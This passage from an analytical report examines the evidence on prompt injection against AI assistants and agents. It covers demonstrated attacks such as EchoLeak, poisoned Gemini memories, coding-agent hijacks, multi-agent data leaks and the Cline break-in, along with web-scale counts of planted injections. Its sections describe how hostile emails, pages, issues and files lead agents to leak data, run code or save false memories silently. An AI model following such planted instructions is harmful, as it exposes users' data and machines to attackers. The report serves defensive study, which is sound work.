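Unit 42 says it grades by intent because defenders can see little of which attacks succeed. This is a sensible way to decide what to investigate first, but it can make an attempt look as serious as a successful attack. For example, Unit 42 rated one page's command to delete the reader's database as critical. The command could do damage only if an agent had access to a database, had permission to delete it and followed the command, so the summariser in the earlier example could read the page without losing any data.

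The scale also sets a target's value in advance, regardless of the application. Unit 42 rates the leak of a system prompt as critical because an attacker could use it to prepare better attacks. Yet when Bing's prompt leaked in 2023, the main result was embarrassment for Microsoft. A leak would be more serious if the prompt contained a password. Making a model repeat a word thousands of times is rated low severity, but it could become expensive for a company that pays for every word its agents produce.

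A count of critical detections therefore measures what attackers attempt. To estimate harm, an investigator would also need to know how many agents read each page, what those agents could do, and how many followed the injected instructions.

### OWASP's ranking

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, placed prompt injection first in the 2026 edition of its top ten types of risk for language model applications, published on 4 August. Exposure of sensitive information came second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it should have, rose from sixth place to third.

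For the first time, OWASP checked its members' judgement against recorded incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one-quarter to the incidents. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on the incidents alone.

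OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach a public database because "teams fight injection hard" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). That may be right, but the low count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers rarely used the method or if victims never learned why their assistant had misbehaved.

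The count of prompt injections could also be low because analysts may classify the same incident differently. If the email assistant sent a user's passwords to a stranger, one analyst might record a prompt injection, another an exposure of sensitive information and a third a case of excessive agency. Invicti finds some of the clearest agreement between the vote and the incidents on excessive agency, which fits the view that an agent's permissions largely determine the damage.

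## Which serious failures have been shown in real products?

Researchers have made commercial AI assistants leak company files, store false memories and run hostile code. They usually attacked live products through their own accounts, which proves that customers were exposed to attack but not that any of them lost anything. Other findings come from laboratory systems that imitate commercial ones. Published cases of confirmed harm to a victim are much rarer.

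### Data theft without a click

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Copilot could read every email and file the employee using it could open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential details from a company's internal files by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot would retrieve the outsider's email along with the internal documents it needed. Instructions in the email made Copilot put those details into a web address in its answer, and the employee's software then contacted that address automatically.

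Copilot could not send email by itself, so a developer who looked only at its tools might have concluded that it lacked the ability to communicate externally, Willison's third condition. The researchers got past Microsoft's detector for injected instructions, its filter for outside links and its list of approved sites from which Copilot could load content.

They reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of known software vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVEs. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that, despite the different scores,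 both records describe a flaw that an attacker could exploit over a network with no privileges and no action by the user.

The researchers stole nothing from a customer, and Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in commercial use. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) also lists earlier demonstrations of data theft from Bing Chat in June 2023 and Slack's AI assistant in August 2024. EchoLeak stands out more for how much company data Copilot could reach and how seriously Microsoft took it.

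Researchers reported a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, to OpenAI in June 2025. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches the web to write reports. Users could also connect the agent to their Gmail accounts, and a hostile email could then make it find sensitive data in the inbox and send that data to an outside address. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there are no known victims.

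The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that nobody was attacked here than it would be for most software flaws. Deep Research runs on OpenAI's computers, so the stolen data might never have passed through the victim's browser or any equipment their employer monitored, and the victim would have had little chance of noticing the theft.

### False memories

Google's assistant Gemini can save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who later attacked Claude Code, paid for a month's subscription in late 2024 to test whether a document could change those facts. He published the result in February 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

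Rehberger asked Gemini to summarise a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions. The summary looked normal, but when he continued the conversation, Gemini saved several false facts about him to its memory, including that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. It then gave the false age when he asked how old he was. Gemini normally avoided using its memory tool while handling untrusted content, but this protection failed.

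Rehberger had reported the problem to Google in December 2024. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. In a statement to Ars Technica, reproduced in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, Google explained that an attacker would have to trick the user into summarising a malicious document, and that saved memories had only a limited effect on a session. Rehberger's post mentions no fix, though Google's reply left open the possibility of one.

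Google's rating was reasonable for Gemini at the time, because the attack needed the user's unwitting help and Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved facts whenever it stored something. Rehberger accepted that such attacks might be infrequent but argued that the effect on one person could still be significant. A false nickname does little harm, but a false allergy or bank account could do a lot if an assistant relied on it months later.

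In April 2025, the security company Tenable reported an attack that made Gemini leak information it had saved about a user, including their name, location and past activities (Tenable, 2025). Google responded by withdrawing the vulnerable version of the model.

Google's point about likelihood is harder to apply to newer personal agents, some of which check a user's inbox on a schedule. Anyone who knows the address can email the agent without having to trick the user into opening anything. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, using a working mail server and invented mailboxes, each containing one hostile email among ordinary ones.

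They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved a false memory, said nothing to the user that gave this away, and then behaved differently because of it in a new session. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases against OpenClaw, a personal agent, running on GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These tests cover what Chu's survey found missing from existing benchmarks.

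The study used real agent software but no real users, and it assumes that users don't inspect what their agents have stored. OpenClaw keeps its memories in ordinary text files, so a careful user could find a false entry. Zhang and colleagues think few would, because the files grow for weeks and never appear in the chat window.

### Code execution and stolen credentials

Through a coding agent, an injection can give an attacker control of a programmer's computer. Brodt and colleagues collected 36 attacks published between February 2023 and January 2026. Of the 21 dated 2025 or later, seven targeted coding assistants. Their collection includes these cases:

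| Date | Product | Where the attacker's text was | What researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | GitHub Copilot | Material in a code repository | Theft of secrets |
| July 2025 | Cursor | A Slack or GitHub message | Running the attacker's code |
| August 2025 | Devin | A website the agent visited | Running code and installing remote-control malware |
| August 2025 | GitHub Copilot | Code, a web page or a GitHub issue | Running the attacker's code |
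| August 2025 | GitHub Copilot | A GitHub issue | A backdoor in a software project |
| August 2025 | Cursor | A ticket in the project tracker Jira | Theft of credentials |

All of these are demonstrations by researchers. In several, the attacker's text was in a place where outsiders are supposed to write. For example, a GitHub issue is a public bug report or feature request, and a maintainer who asks an agent to handle one is using the agent as intended.

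In August 2025, Microsoft patched CVE-2025-53773, a flaw that let attackers run code through Copilot. Once an attacker can run code, the attack no longer depends much on the language model. In the Devin case, the injection only got the first program onto the machine, and ordinary malware then kept control of it. Making the model more resistant to injection later would not remove that malware.

Trail of Bits, a security company, showed that planted text could make Copilot add a backdoor that could pass human code review to a software project. Anyone who later installed the software would get the backdoor too, even if they had never used an AI agent.

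*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Tenet Security described a way to trick coding agents into running an attacker's code. In July, eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reported that 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, had demonstrated how a clean-looking repository could lead Claude Code to give an attacker remote access, putting the programmer's credentials at risk.

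A flaw in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, that allowed data theft became public in August. The attack required a user to open a folder of files prepared by the attacker and send the agent a message, according to The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026). Programmers do both every day with other people's code.

### Spread between agents and users

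Some injections make an agent pass the attacker's instructions on to other agents or people. Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" is too narrow a name for such attacks and call them promptware, or malware that takes the form of a prompt.

One review divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker gets text into the model's context, overcomes the model's restrictions, learns what the application can reach, makes the instructions persist, sends new ones, spreads the attack and achieves the final goal. An attack can skip stages, and none in the review went through more than five. None of the three attacks from 2023 went through at least four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 to January 2026. The number of attacks that spread rose from none to three and then eight over the same periods.

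These figures show that researchers have demonstrated more elaborate attacks, but they can't show how the threat to users has changed, because the collection consists of prominent cases, mostly demonstrations, rather than a representative sample. Even a simple injection also scores high on this scale, because an attack that overrides an application's instructions and leaks one file has already gone through three stages.

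Self-spreading attacks, or worms, are the clearest reason to treat injection like malware. In March 2024 researchers demonstrated a worm called Morris II on test email assistants. A hostile email made an assistant copy the attacker's instructions into the messages it sent, where the recipients' assistants would read them. By January 2026 researchers had combined this kind of copying with lasting memory in an attack on ChatGPT itself. Brodt and colleagues list this attack as ZombieAgent.

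An attack can also spread between applications on one person's devices. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's live Gemini assistants using emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. One invitation led the assistant to operate smart home devices and start covert surveillance through the video-calling program Zoom. The attacker needed access only to the calendar, because the assistant already had permission to control the smart home devices and Zoom.

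*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) studied a team of company agents in a laboratory system with an invented employee database, not a commercial product. A coordinating agent took questions from staff and passed work to two others, one that searched the database and one that sent email. The database held names and departments in a public table and social security numbers in a private one, which the database agent could open only for users with permission.

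This access rule would have stopped an attacker who asked for the numbers directly, so the researchers placed instructions in the public table. They then waited for someone with access to the private numbers to ask an ordinary question, such as which department Mark worked in. The database agent read the instructions while looking for the answer and fetched the private numbers, which that person's permissions allowed. It passed them to the coordinator with a request to send them on, and the email agent sent them to the attacker, all without any agent exceeding its intended access.

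The researchers ran the test 3,000 times on each of five models from 2025. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the data about once in every four to nine questions, depending on the set-up, and GPT-4.1 about once in every 17 to 56. The small reasoning model o4-mini leaked it in one of its 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

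Claude Sonnet 4 was less reliable when the researchers used it as the coordinator and GPT-4.1 mini for the other jobs. This team leaked the data about once in every six to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had reworded the attacker's request before passing it on, and the new wording gave Claude no sign that anything was wrong. A company that tests its best model alone could therefore overestimate how safe the whole team is.

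Even a low rate can matter when many people use a system. If 100 employees ask one question a day and each question has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a leak, the probability of at least one leak within five days is

1 − (1 − 1/500)^500 ≈ 0.63

This assumes that every question leads the database agent to the planted text and that each attempt is independent. Real employees would ask about many other things, which would slow the leak. Naik and colleagues also do not establish how an attacker would get text into the public table, though they suggest that a customer complaint filed automatically might be enough.

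### Corrupted decisions

An injection can also change a judgement without stealing data or running code. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers with hidden instructions for any AI system reading them to give a favourable review. The papers' lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to judge papers before accepting them, and some of these reviewers give the paper to a chatbot, even where the rules forbid it. The attack can work even if the chatbot has no tools or access to private data.

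One author, a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, defended the instructions as a way to counter lazy reviewers who used AI. The organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, said that hiding a prompt to obtain a favourable review was scientific misconduct. Manipulating the result is unfair even if a reviewer breaks the rules by using a chatbot, because it harms other authors competing for the same places.

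These were attempts to influence real decisions, but Nikkei did not show that any of the papers had received a better review. To find out, an investigator would need to know which reviewers had used a chatbot, though they have good reason not to admit it, and what the chatbot would have written about a copy without the injected instructions.

Job applicants have also tried prompt injection on recruitment software. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that ManpowerGroup, a large recruitment company, was detecting hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI. Some of that text may be extra keywords, an older trick for getting through search filters, rather than instructions to a model. The figure also covers only the text that ManpowerGroup caught, so it can't show how many applicants got an interview because of hidden text.

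Brodt and colleagues cite a December 2024 test in which hidden text on a web page changed the answers that ChatGPT's search feature gave.

They also describe what they call the first real-world financial impact of promptware. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in control of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Freysa was a public game in which players paid for the chance to talk the agent into releasing a prize fund. The case shows that an agent with strict orders to protect money could be talked into giving it away, but it is poor evidence of harm because the game's creators had invited the attack.

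### Browser assistants and forged clicks

Several findings about AI agents appeared within about ten days in July 2026, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presented four of them as examples of the same flaw. Only one, a study of false memories planted by email, clearly involved prompt injection. Another concerned tampering with a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and a third was a survey of the connectors that link models to other services.

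Claude for Chrome, a browser extension from Anthropic, can read a user's Gmail, calendar and most recent Google document. It offers nine ready-made tasks, which start when the user clicks on them. Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could fake the click and start a task. By default, the user still had to approve the action, but if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, the task ran without any further check.

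Manifold scored the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 with default settings and 9.6 in automatic mode. It reported the flaw to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because the company was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, examined the code in July and found that the current version was still vulnerable. Anthropic had released no patch by 14 July.

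Manifold classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, but it doesn't fit the definition well because the attacker supplied no instructions. Anthropic had written all nine tasks, and the model was right to carry out the one it received. The mistake was in ordinary code that failed to check whether a person had clicked. Switching to a different Claude model made no difference, and Manifold believed that a one-line change to the extension would reject fake clicks. No comparable change would make a model reliably ignore instructions in an email.

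An earlier flaw in the same extension, ClaudeBleed, was a mixture of the two. An attacker could write instructions and send them to Claude through another extension, but the cause was again a software error in controlling who could send Claude messages. In May, Anthropic limited outside requests to the nine fixed tasks. Attackers could then no longer write their own instructions, but they could still use the fake click.

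LayerX, the security company that found ClaudeBleed, has also attacked the models in AI browsers more directly. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the company tricked several of these browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, into ignoring their safeguards and leaking credentials. Checking for fake clicks would not have prevented this, because the deception worked on the browsers' own models.

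Coding agents also have ordinary software flaws. In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, which affected Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. These agents let users choose a specific, reviewed version of a plug-in but did not check that the installed code matched it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes the flaw as a way to run hostile code without the user clicking anything. An attacker could do as much damage as in the Copilot and Cursor cases without having to deceive a model.

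### Attempts on real users in late 2026

Underhill (2026) wrote in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection by August 2026. Two incidents later that year involved people who had not agreed to take part in a test.

On 22 October the security company Forever Security reported finding a planted file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file was named AGENTS.md, and many coding agents treat files with that name as instructions for the project they are working on. It contained an instruction to install a software package already known to be malicious. Marc David writes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) that the company stopped the customer's agent before any code ran but could not find out how the file had got there.

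This was an attempt on a real user, and the outcome depended on outside software, which blocked the agent. Forever Security then tested similar files itself and hijacked both Codex and Claude Code. The account, which does not identify the customer, comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks. People don't normally expect a downloaded file to contain instructions that their software will follow, so David advises them never to start an agent in a folder they don't control.

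In the other incident, the injected text came from a large technology company, Alibaba Cloud. In early December, a developer in China was using the company's official command-line tool through an AI agent. After about an hour, ordinary requests began to return instructions for the agent to provide the computer's login name and internet address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions and tools. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a post in which the developer pointed out that none of this was related to the requests.

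The developer sent nothing back. He repeated the requests with a separate program and confirmed that the answers came from Alibaba Cloud's own servers. Another user could not reproduce the problem, but the company then admitted it had sent the text. It said frequent calls from an agent had triggered a defence against automated abuse, and that it would use the information only for security. This explanation is incomplete, because the developer later got the same text in response to a single request.

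This was an indirect injection, even if the motive was defensive, because Alibaba Cloud had no authority to tell a customer's agent to collect information from the customer's computer. It did have the right to refuse requests that looked abusive. The company says it will no longer return such measures in the form of prompts. There is no sign that any agent sent the data, but Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

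## Are attackers using prompt injection, and do they copy published research?

People do plant prompt injections on the public web. Most of those researchers have found are crude, many come from website owners who want to keep AI systems away, and very few try to steal data. There is less evidence that attackers copy published research, and the best of it comes from a break-in at one software project and from free marketing tools that businesses used to influence AI assistants.

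### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Checking that many pages with a language model would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They took the phrases from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then added variations in wording.

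Tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases that injections use, so two reviewers sorted the matches, often in groups, by whether the text was an instruction to an AI system or only discussed such instructions. They classed 12,075 of the archive's 27,860 matches as instructions. These came from 285 hosts and 9,676 pages, or about one page in every 124,000.

The researchers' full collection is larger, with 15,387 injections. The rest came from Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected computers. Khodayari and colleagues searched these only for pages that matched their phrases, so the extra cases show what injections look like but not how common they are.

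In the archive, website operators had written 80.6% of the injections into their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that organisations or individuals had posted on a platform, such as job adverts. Comments and other user posts accounted for less than 2%, so few of the injections fit the common description of indirect injection, in which an outsider slips text into a page that other people trust.

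The researchers also worked out what each injection was for. Some had more than one aim, so the counts add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | Asking for random numbers instead of a summary |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Forbidding reuse of someone's profile |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | Asking any AI filling in a form to include a certain word |
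| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | A new, unrelated task |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Asking for only positive reviews |
| Steal data | 13 | Asking for the system prompt |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but much of it may also be defensive. A site owner who tells an AI to return random numbers may only want to stop a company from copying the site, and the researchers found that the main targets were programs that collect pages in bulk. The 157 injections that contained commands are more worrying. Some of the commands would delete files or databases if an agent ran them. Of the 13 attempts to steal data, nine targeted a system prompt and four targeted other secrets.

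Many of the texts were nearly identical. The researchers grouped them into 363 templates, each a sentence or short passage that appeared with small changes, such as a different number or subject. Fifty-four of them covered 95% of the cases. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

### Whether the injections would work

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether such texts could influence a model. They picked 100 different injections at random and, for each one, asked 13 models to summarise a page containing it. Every model received every page in four formats: plain text, the page's HTML code, the server's full response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers read the answers from all 5,200 trials.

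The 13 models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials on plain text and in between 0.2% and 1.1% of trials in the formats that kept the page's structure. Small open models did worst, following it in 8% of plain-text trials. Commercial models with private weights followed it in only five of 800 trials. In six trials, a model warned about the injection and then followed it.

The researchers think structure helps because it shows the model that the instruction is separate from what a human visitor reads. But this explains only part of the difference. HTML code and full server responses are long, and some models could not take in the whole page. They gave no usable answer in 20.3% of the HTML trials and 25.8% of the full-response trials, and these failures are not evidence that the models can resist an attack.

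The models also had no tools, so the tests didn't measure how often an agent would pay a scammer or delete a file. An agent might do worse than these models because it has more decisions to make, or it might do better because other software checks its actions. The sample gave a rare text the same weight as one that appears on thousands of pages, so the rates don't describe the typical page.

### Google's repeated scans

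In April 2026 Google published its own study of Common Crawl, *AI threats in the wild*, by Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande. They also began by searching for known phrases. Google's model Gemini then classified each match by whether it fit the page's subject or seemed out of place, and people reviewed the results.

Most of what they found was harmless or commercial. Some site owners planted pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, and others wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them. One site owner tried to waste an agent's time by sending it to a page that never finishes loading.

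The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and Google's example was a website author's experiment. Several pages contained instructions for agents to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought the example it showed was unlikely to succeed. Google also did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as attacks using the data theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. It took this as a sign that attackers had not yet used that research at scale.

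Google repeated the scan on several snapshots, each with two to three billion pages, and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated. This is plausible, since agents can now do more on an attacker's behalf, but the 32% increase is weak evidence for it because Google gives no counts. The increase could be from 25 cases to 33, which a few new websites could explain, or from 2,500 to 3,300. Three months is also a short period for identifying a trend.

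### What security companies found

The more alarming reports come from Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Proofpoint and Check Point, which all sell protection against these attacks. They can see attacks on their customers that academics can't, but they choose which cases to publish and have a commercial reason to make the threat sound urgent. Google and Microsoft sell security products too, although Google's study was fairly restrained. Khodayari and colleagues are mostly university and research institute staff.

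Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reported in March 2026 that attackers were now using indirect injection on the web. Its main example was a page advertising military glasses, with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that checks adverts to approve it. This is good evidence of criminal intent, because the text would be useful only to a seller trying to get past such a check.

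The case isn't evidence that the attack worked. In a heading, Unit 42 calls the case the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but later says it knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use. Unit 42 also doesn't identify any system that read the page.

Unit 42 also classified the injections it detected by the attacker's aim. The most common was producing irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content checks (9.5%). Destruction looks far more common here than in the archive study, where injections containing commands made up about 1% of the total, but the two teams used different categories and examined different pages. Unit 42 gives no totals, so its 14.2% could represent a handful of pages or several hundred.

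In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two scams. The first was a website posing as documentation for a programming library. It told agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, payable by card or cryptocurrency. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the site was also an ordinary scam. Zscaler found ten related GitHub projects that linked to similar sites. The second scam was a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with text telling AI systems that the copy was the official site.

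Zscaler tested both sites on 26 models. For the first, it built an agent that could browse the web and make payments with no spending limit, but used no real money. Four models made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. For the second, it asked the models which sites they would trust. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it was given other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was given nothing else. None of the 26 accepted it when they were also given the real DeBank site.

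Zscaler says these results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but they come from its own test environment. The closest thing to evidence of a victim is that the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments. SC Media reports that none matched the small amount requested on the site, so they probably came from something else. A Zscaler research director told the magazine that the low price might be meant to stay within an agent's spending limit and avoid fraud alerts.

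Later accounts left out some of this uncertainty. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, says the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". The summary is marked as AI-generated, and Zscaler had reported no such losses, but anyone counting incidents from the database would record a successful theft.

Adding up the attacks in the companies' reports would also exaggerate the total, because some websites appear in more than one report. A site that tried to make agents buy running shoes is on both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's. Another, which told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, is on Unit 42's list and on the security company Forcepoint's list, as reproduced in OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026).

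Forcepoint published its findings in the same week as Google. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains that looked unrelated, and thought this suggested organised tooling. It's also possible that one person owns several of the sites, or that their owners copied a sentence they saw elsewhere.

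### Tools for sale

Criminal forums provide better evidence of organised tooling. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, found sellers advertising software that writes injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Underhill's August article on criminal tools was based on this report, so it is not independent evidence.

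An advert for a tool suggests that the seller expects to find customers, but it doesn't show that the tool works. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text that one of the tools put in a PDF. It had seen little use of indirect injection in actual attacks. Its researchers suspect that criminals have had little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. Proofpoint sells a defence against injections in email, so reporting little use of them goes against its commercial interest and deserves some weight.

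Kiri Addison (2026) likewise wrote in May, in a Japanese-language article for the security company Darktrace, that there were still very few confirmed cases of harm. Darktrace also sells email security.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) suggests that attackers are using prompt injection more. Detections of longer malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all prompts the company observed. Check Point links the increase to indirect injection, because attacks hidden in documents or aimed at agents tend to be longer. But length is an indirect measure, since a long jailbreak typed by a user could also be counted and an injection in an email may be only one sentence. The figures may also reflect a change in Check Point's customers or its detector.

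The company has also found injection used against security tools. In 2025 it reported malicious software containing a message meant to make any AI system analysing the software classify it as harmless. BusinessGhana's *AI Evasion The Next Frontier of Malware Techniques* reports that the attempt failed. As with the advert for military glasses, criminals tried injection where an AI system stood between them and their victims.

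Forums may give a misleading picture of attackers' skill. In a report on malicious software built with AI, Check Point Research (2026) observed that the most capable developers leave far fewer traces on open forums than beginners do. If the same is true of prompt injection, researchers watching the forums will mostly see the less skilled attackers.

### What the searches miss

A keyword search finds only injections whose wording resembles something the researchers already know. The passport request in the earlier email example could be an ordinary polite sentence, without the usual phrases about ignoring instructions. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed injections that were worded in unfamiliar ways, disguised, placed inside images or written in languages other than English, so they describe their count as a minimum.

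Web archives also leave out many of the places where an attack would be most useful. Common Crawl doesn't collect email, private documents or chat messages, and it skips most social media because those sites require a login or block crawlers. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, two of the most serious flaws demonstrated by researchers, were both exploited through email, so neither web study could have found an attempt to repeat them. Both studies would also have missed the AGENTS.md file that turned up in a customer's Downloads folder in October 2026. A hostile site can also send an ordinary page to the archive and a different one to an AI agent.

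The studies are also getting old. Google's latest figures are for February 2026, five months before Proofpoint described the tools for sale. Agents that read email and spend money have since become more widely available, which gives attackers more targets.

Because of these gaps, the true number of attempts is higher than the counts, though nobody knows by how much. The number of successful attacks could still be small. None of these studies recorded what a real user's agent did after reading a planted page. The companies that run assistants are in the best position to find out how many attacks succeed, since their systems handle both the text an agent reads and the actions it takes.

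### Evidence of copying

In the archive study, 54 templates covered nearly all the cases, but much of that repetition happened within single websites. Four of the ten most common templates each appeared on only one host, where the owner had put the same text on hundreds of pages, and another appeared on two hosts. Repetition within a site doesn't show whether its owner had read any research.

A second problem is that the researchers built their list of search phrases from published attacks, so the injections they found were bound to resemble published attacks. Their search would probably have missed an attacker who had invented something new. The most common injections are also so simple that people could easily have written them without help. The instruction to ignore what came before has been public since Goodside's experiment in 2022 and has spread far beyond the research literature.

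Google's result is more informative because it concerns attacks that took skill to develop. If criminals had been pasting the published data theft prompts into large numbers of web pages, a search of billions of pages should have found some of them. The result is reasonable evidence that such copying was not widespread on the public web by February 2026. It is much weaker evidence about email, for which some of those attacks were designed. Google doesn't say which published prompts it looked for, and a search for general phrases could miss a reworded prompt.

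The military glasses page has labels in its code for the different methods, as if its author had been working through a list. The list may have come from a publication or a criminal tool, or a language model may have written the whole page. Unit 42 doesn't identify a source, so the labels are consistent with copying but don't prove it.

A clearer example is companies' misuse of "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, which Microsoft (2026) reported in February. A visitor who clicks one expects a summary, but the button also passes the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. This counts as indirect injection, as does text that a user is tricked into pasting.

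Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts, all following a similar pattern, from 31 companies in 14 industries. According to The Decoder, Microsoft attributes their rapid spread partly to free tools that produce the buttons, which their makers market as a way to get more attention from AI systems. The people using these tools reused published material, and the ready-made software let them do it with almost no skill. But they were marketers using a product for its advertised purpose, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how criminals use security research.

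### The Cline break-in

The strongest evidence that an attacker reused a researcher's work comes from Cline, an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its maintainers set up a Claude-based assistant to answer new GitHub issues automatically. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the assistant had excessive permissions. Anyone with a GitHub account could write an issue title that made it run commands, and then interfere with the versions of Cline that users install. The flaw was related to PromptPwnd, research published earlier on AI agents in similar automated systems.

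Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and tried to warn the maintainers privately, but got no response. He had put a working demonstration in his own test repository. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* says that an unknown person found it there and used it against Cline.

The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* records that on 28 January 2026 someone opened an issue containing an injection. Khan published his account of the flaw on 9 February, and the maintainers removed the assistant about half an hour later. They began replacing the exposed credentials the next day but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used a publishing credential to release an altered version of Cline.

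According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the altered version of Cline was available for roughly eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, the personal agent described earlier, on the computers of people who downloaded it. OpenClaw is legitimate software and the altered version stole nothing, but the same access would have let the attacker distribute something harmful.

This was a real break-in that affected people who had not agreed to a test. Injection's role is less certain because, as SafeDep points out, nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the credential. The January issue, the known flaw and the later release make injection the most likely explanation. The claim that the attacker worked from Khan's demonstration is based on an account by grith, which, like SafeDep, is a security company.

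If grith is right, the attacker copied working material 12 days before Khan's article appeared, so the article can't have caused that first attempt. The article did lead to a fix, which his private messages had not. The case therefore gives some support both for restricting working demonstrations and for publishing.

One incident can't show how often attackers copy research, or whether this attacker would have succeeded without the demonstration. A better test would be to count attempts that match a distinctive published attack before and after its publication date, in the places where it could work. Google repeated its scan over time, and Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the pages they had found, but neither group compared its findings with publication dates in this way. For attacks sent by email, such a test would need records that only email providers, their customers and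 security companies hold.

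## How far can prompt injection be prevented?

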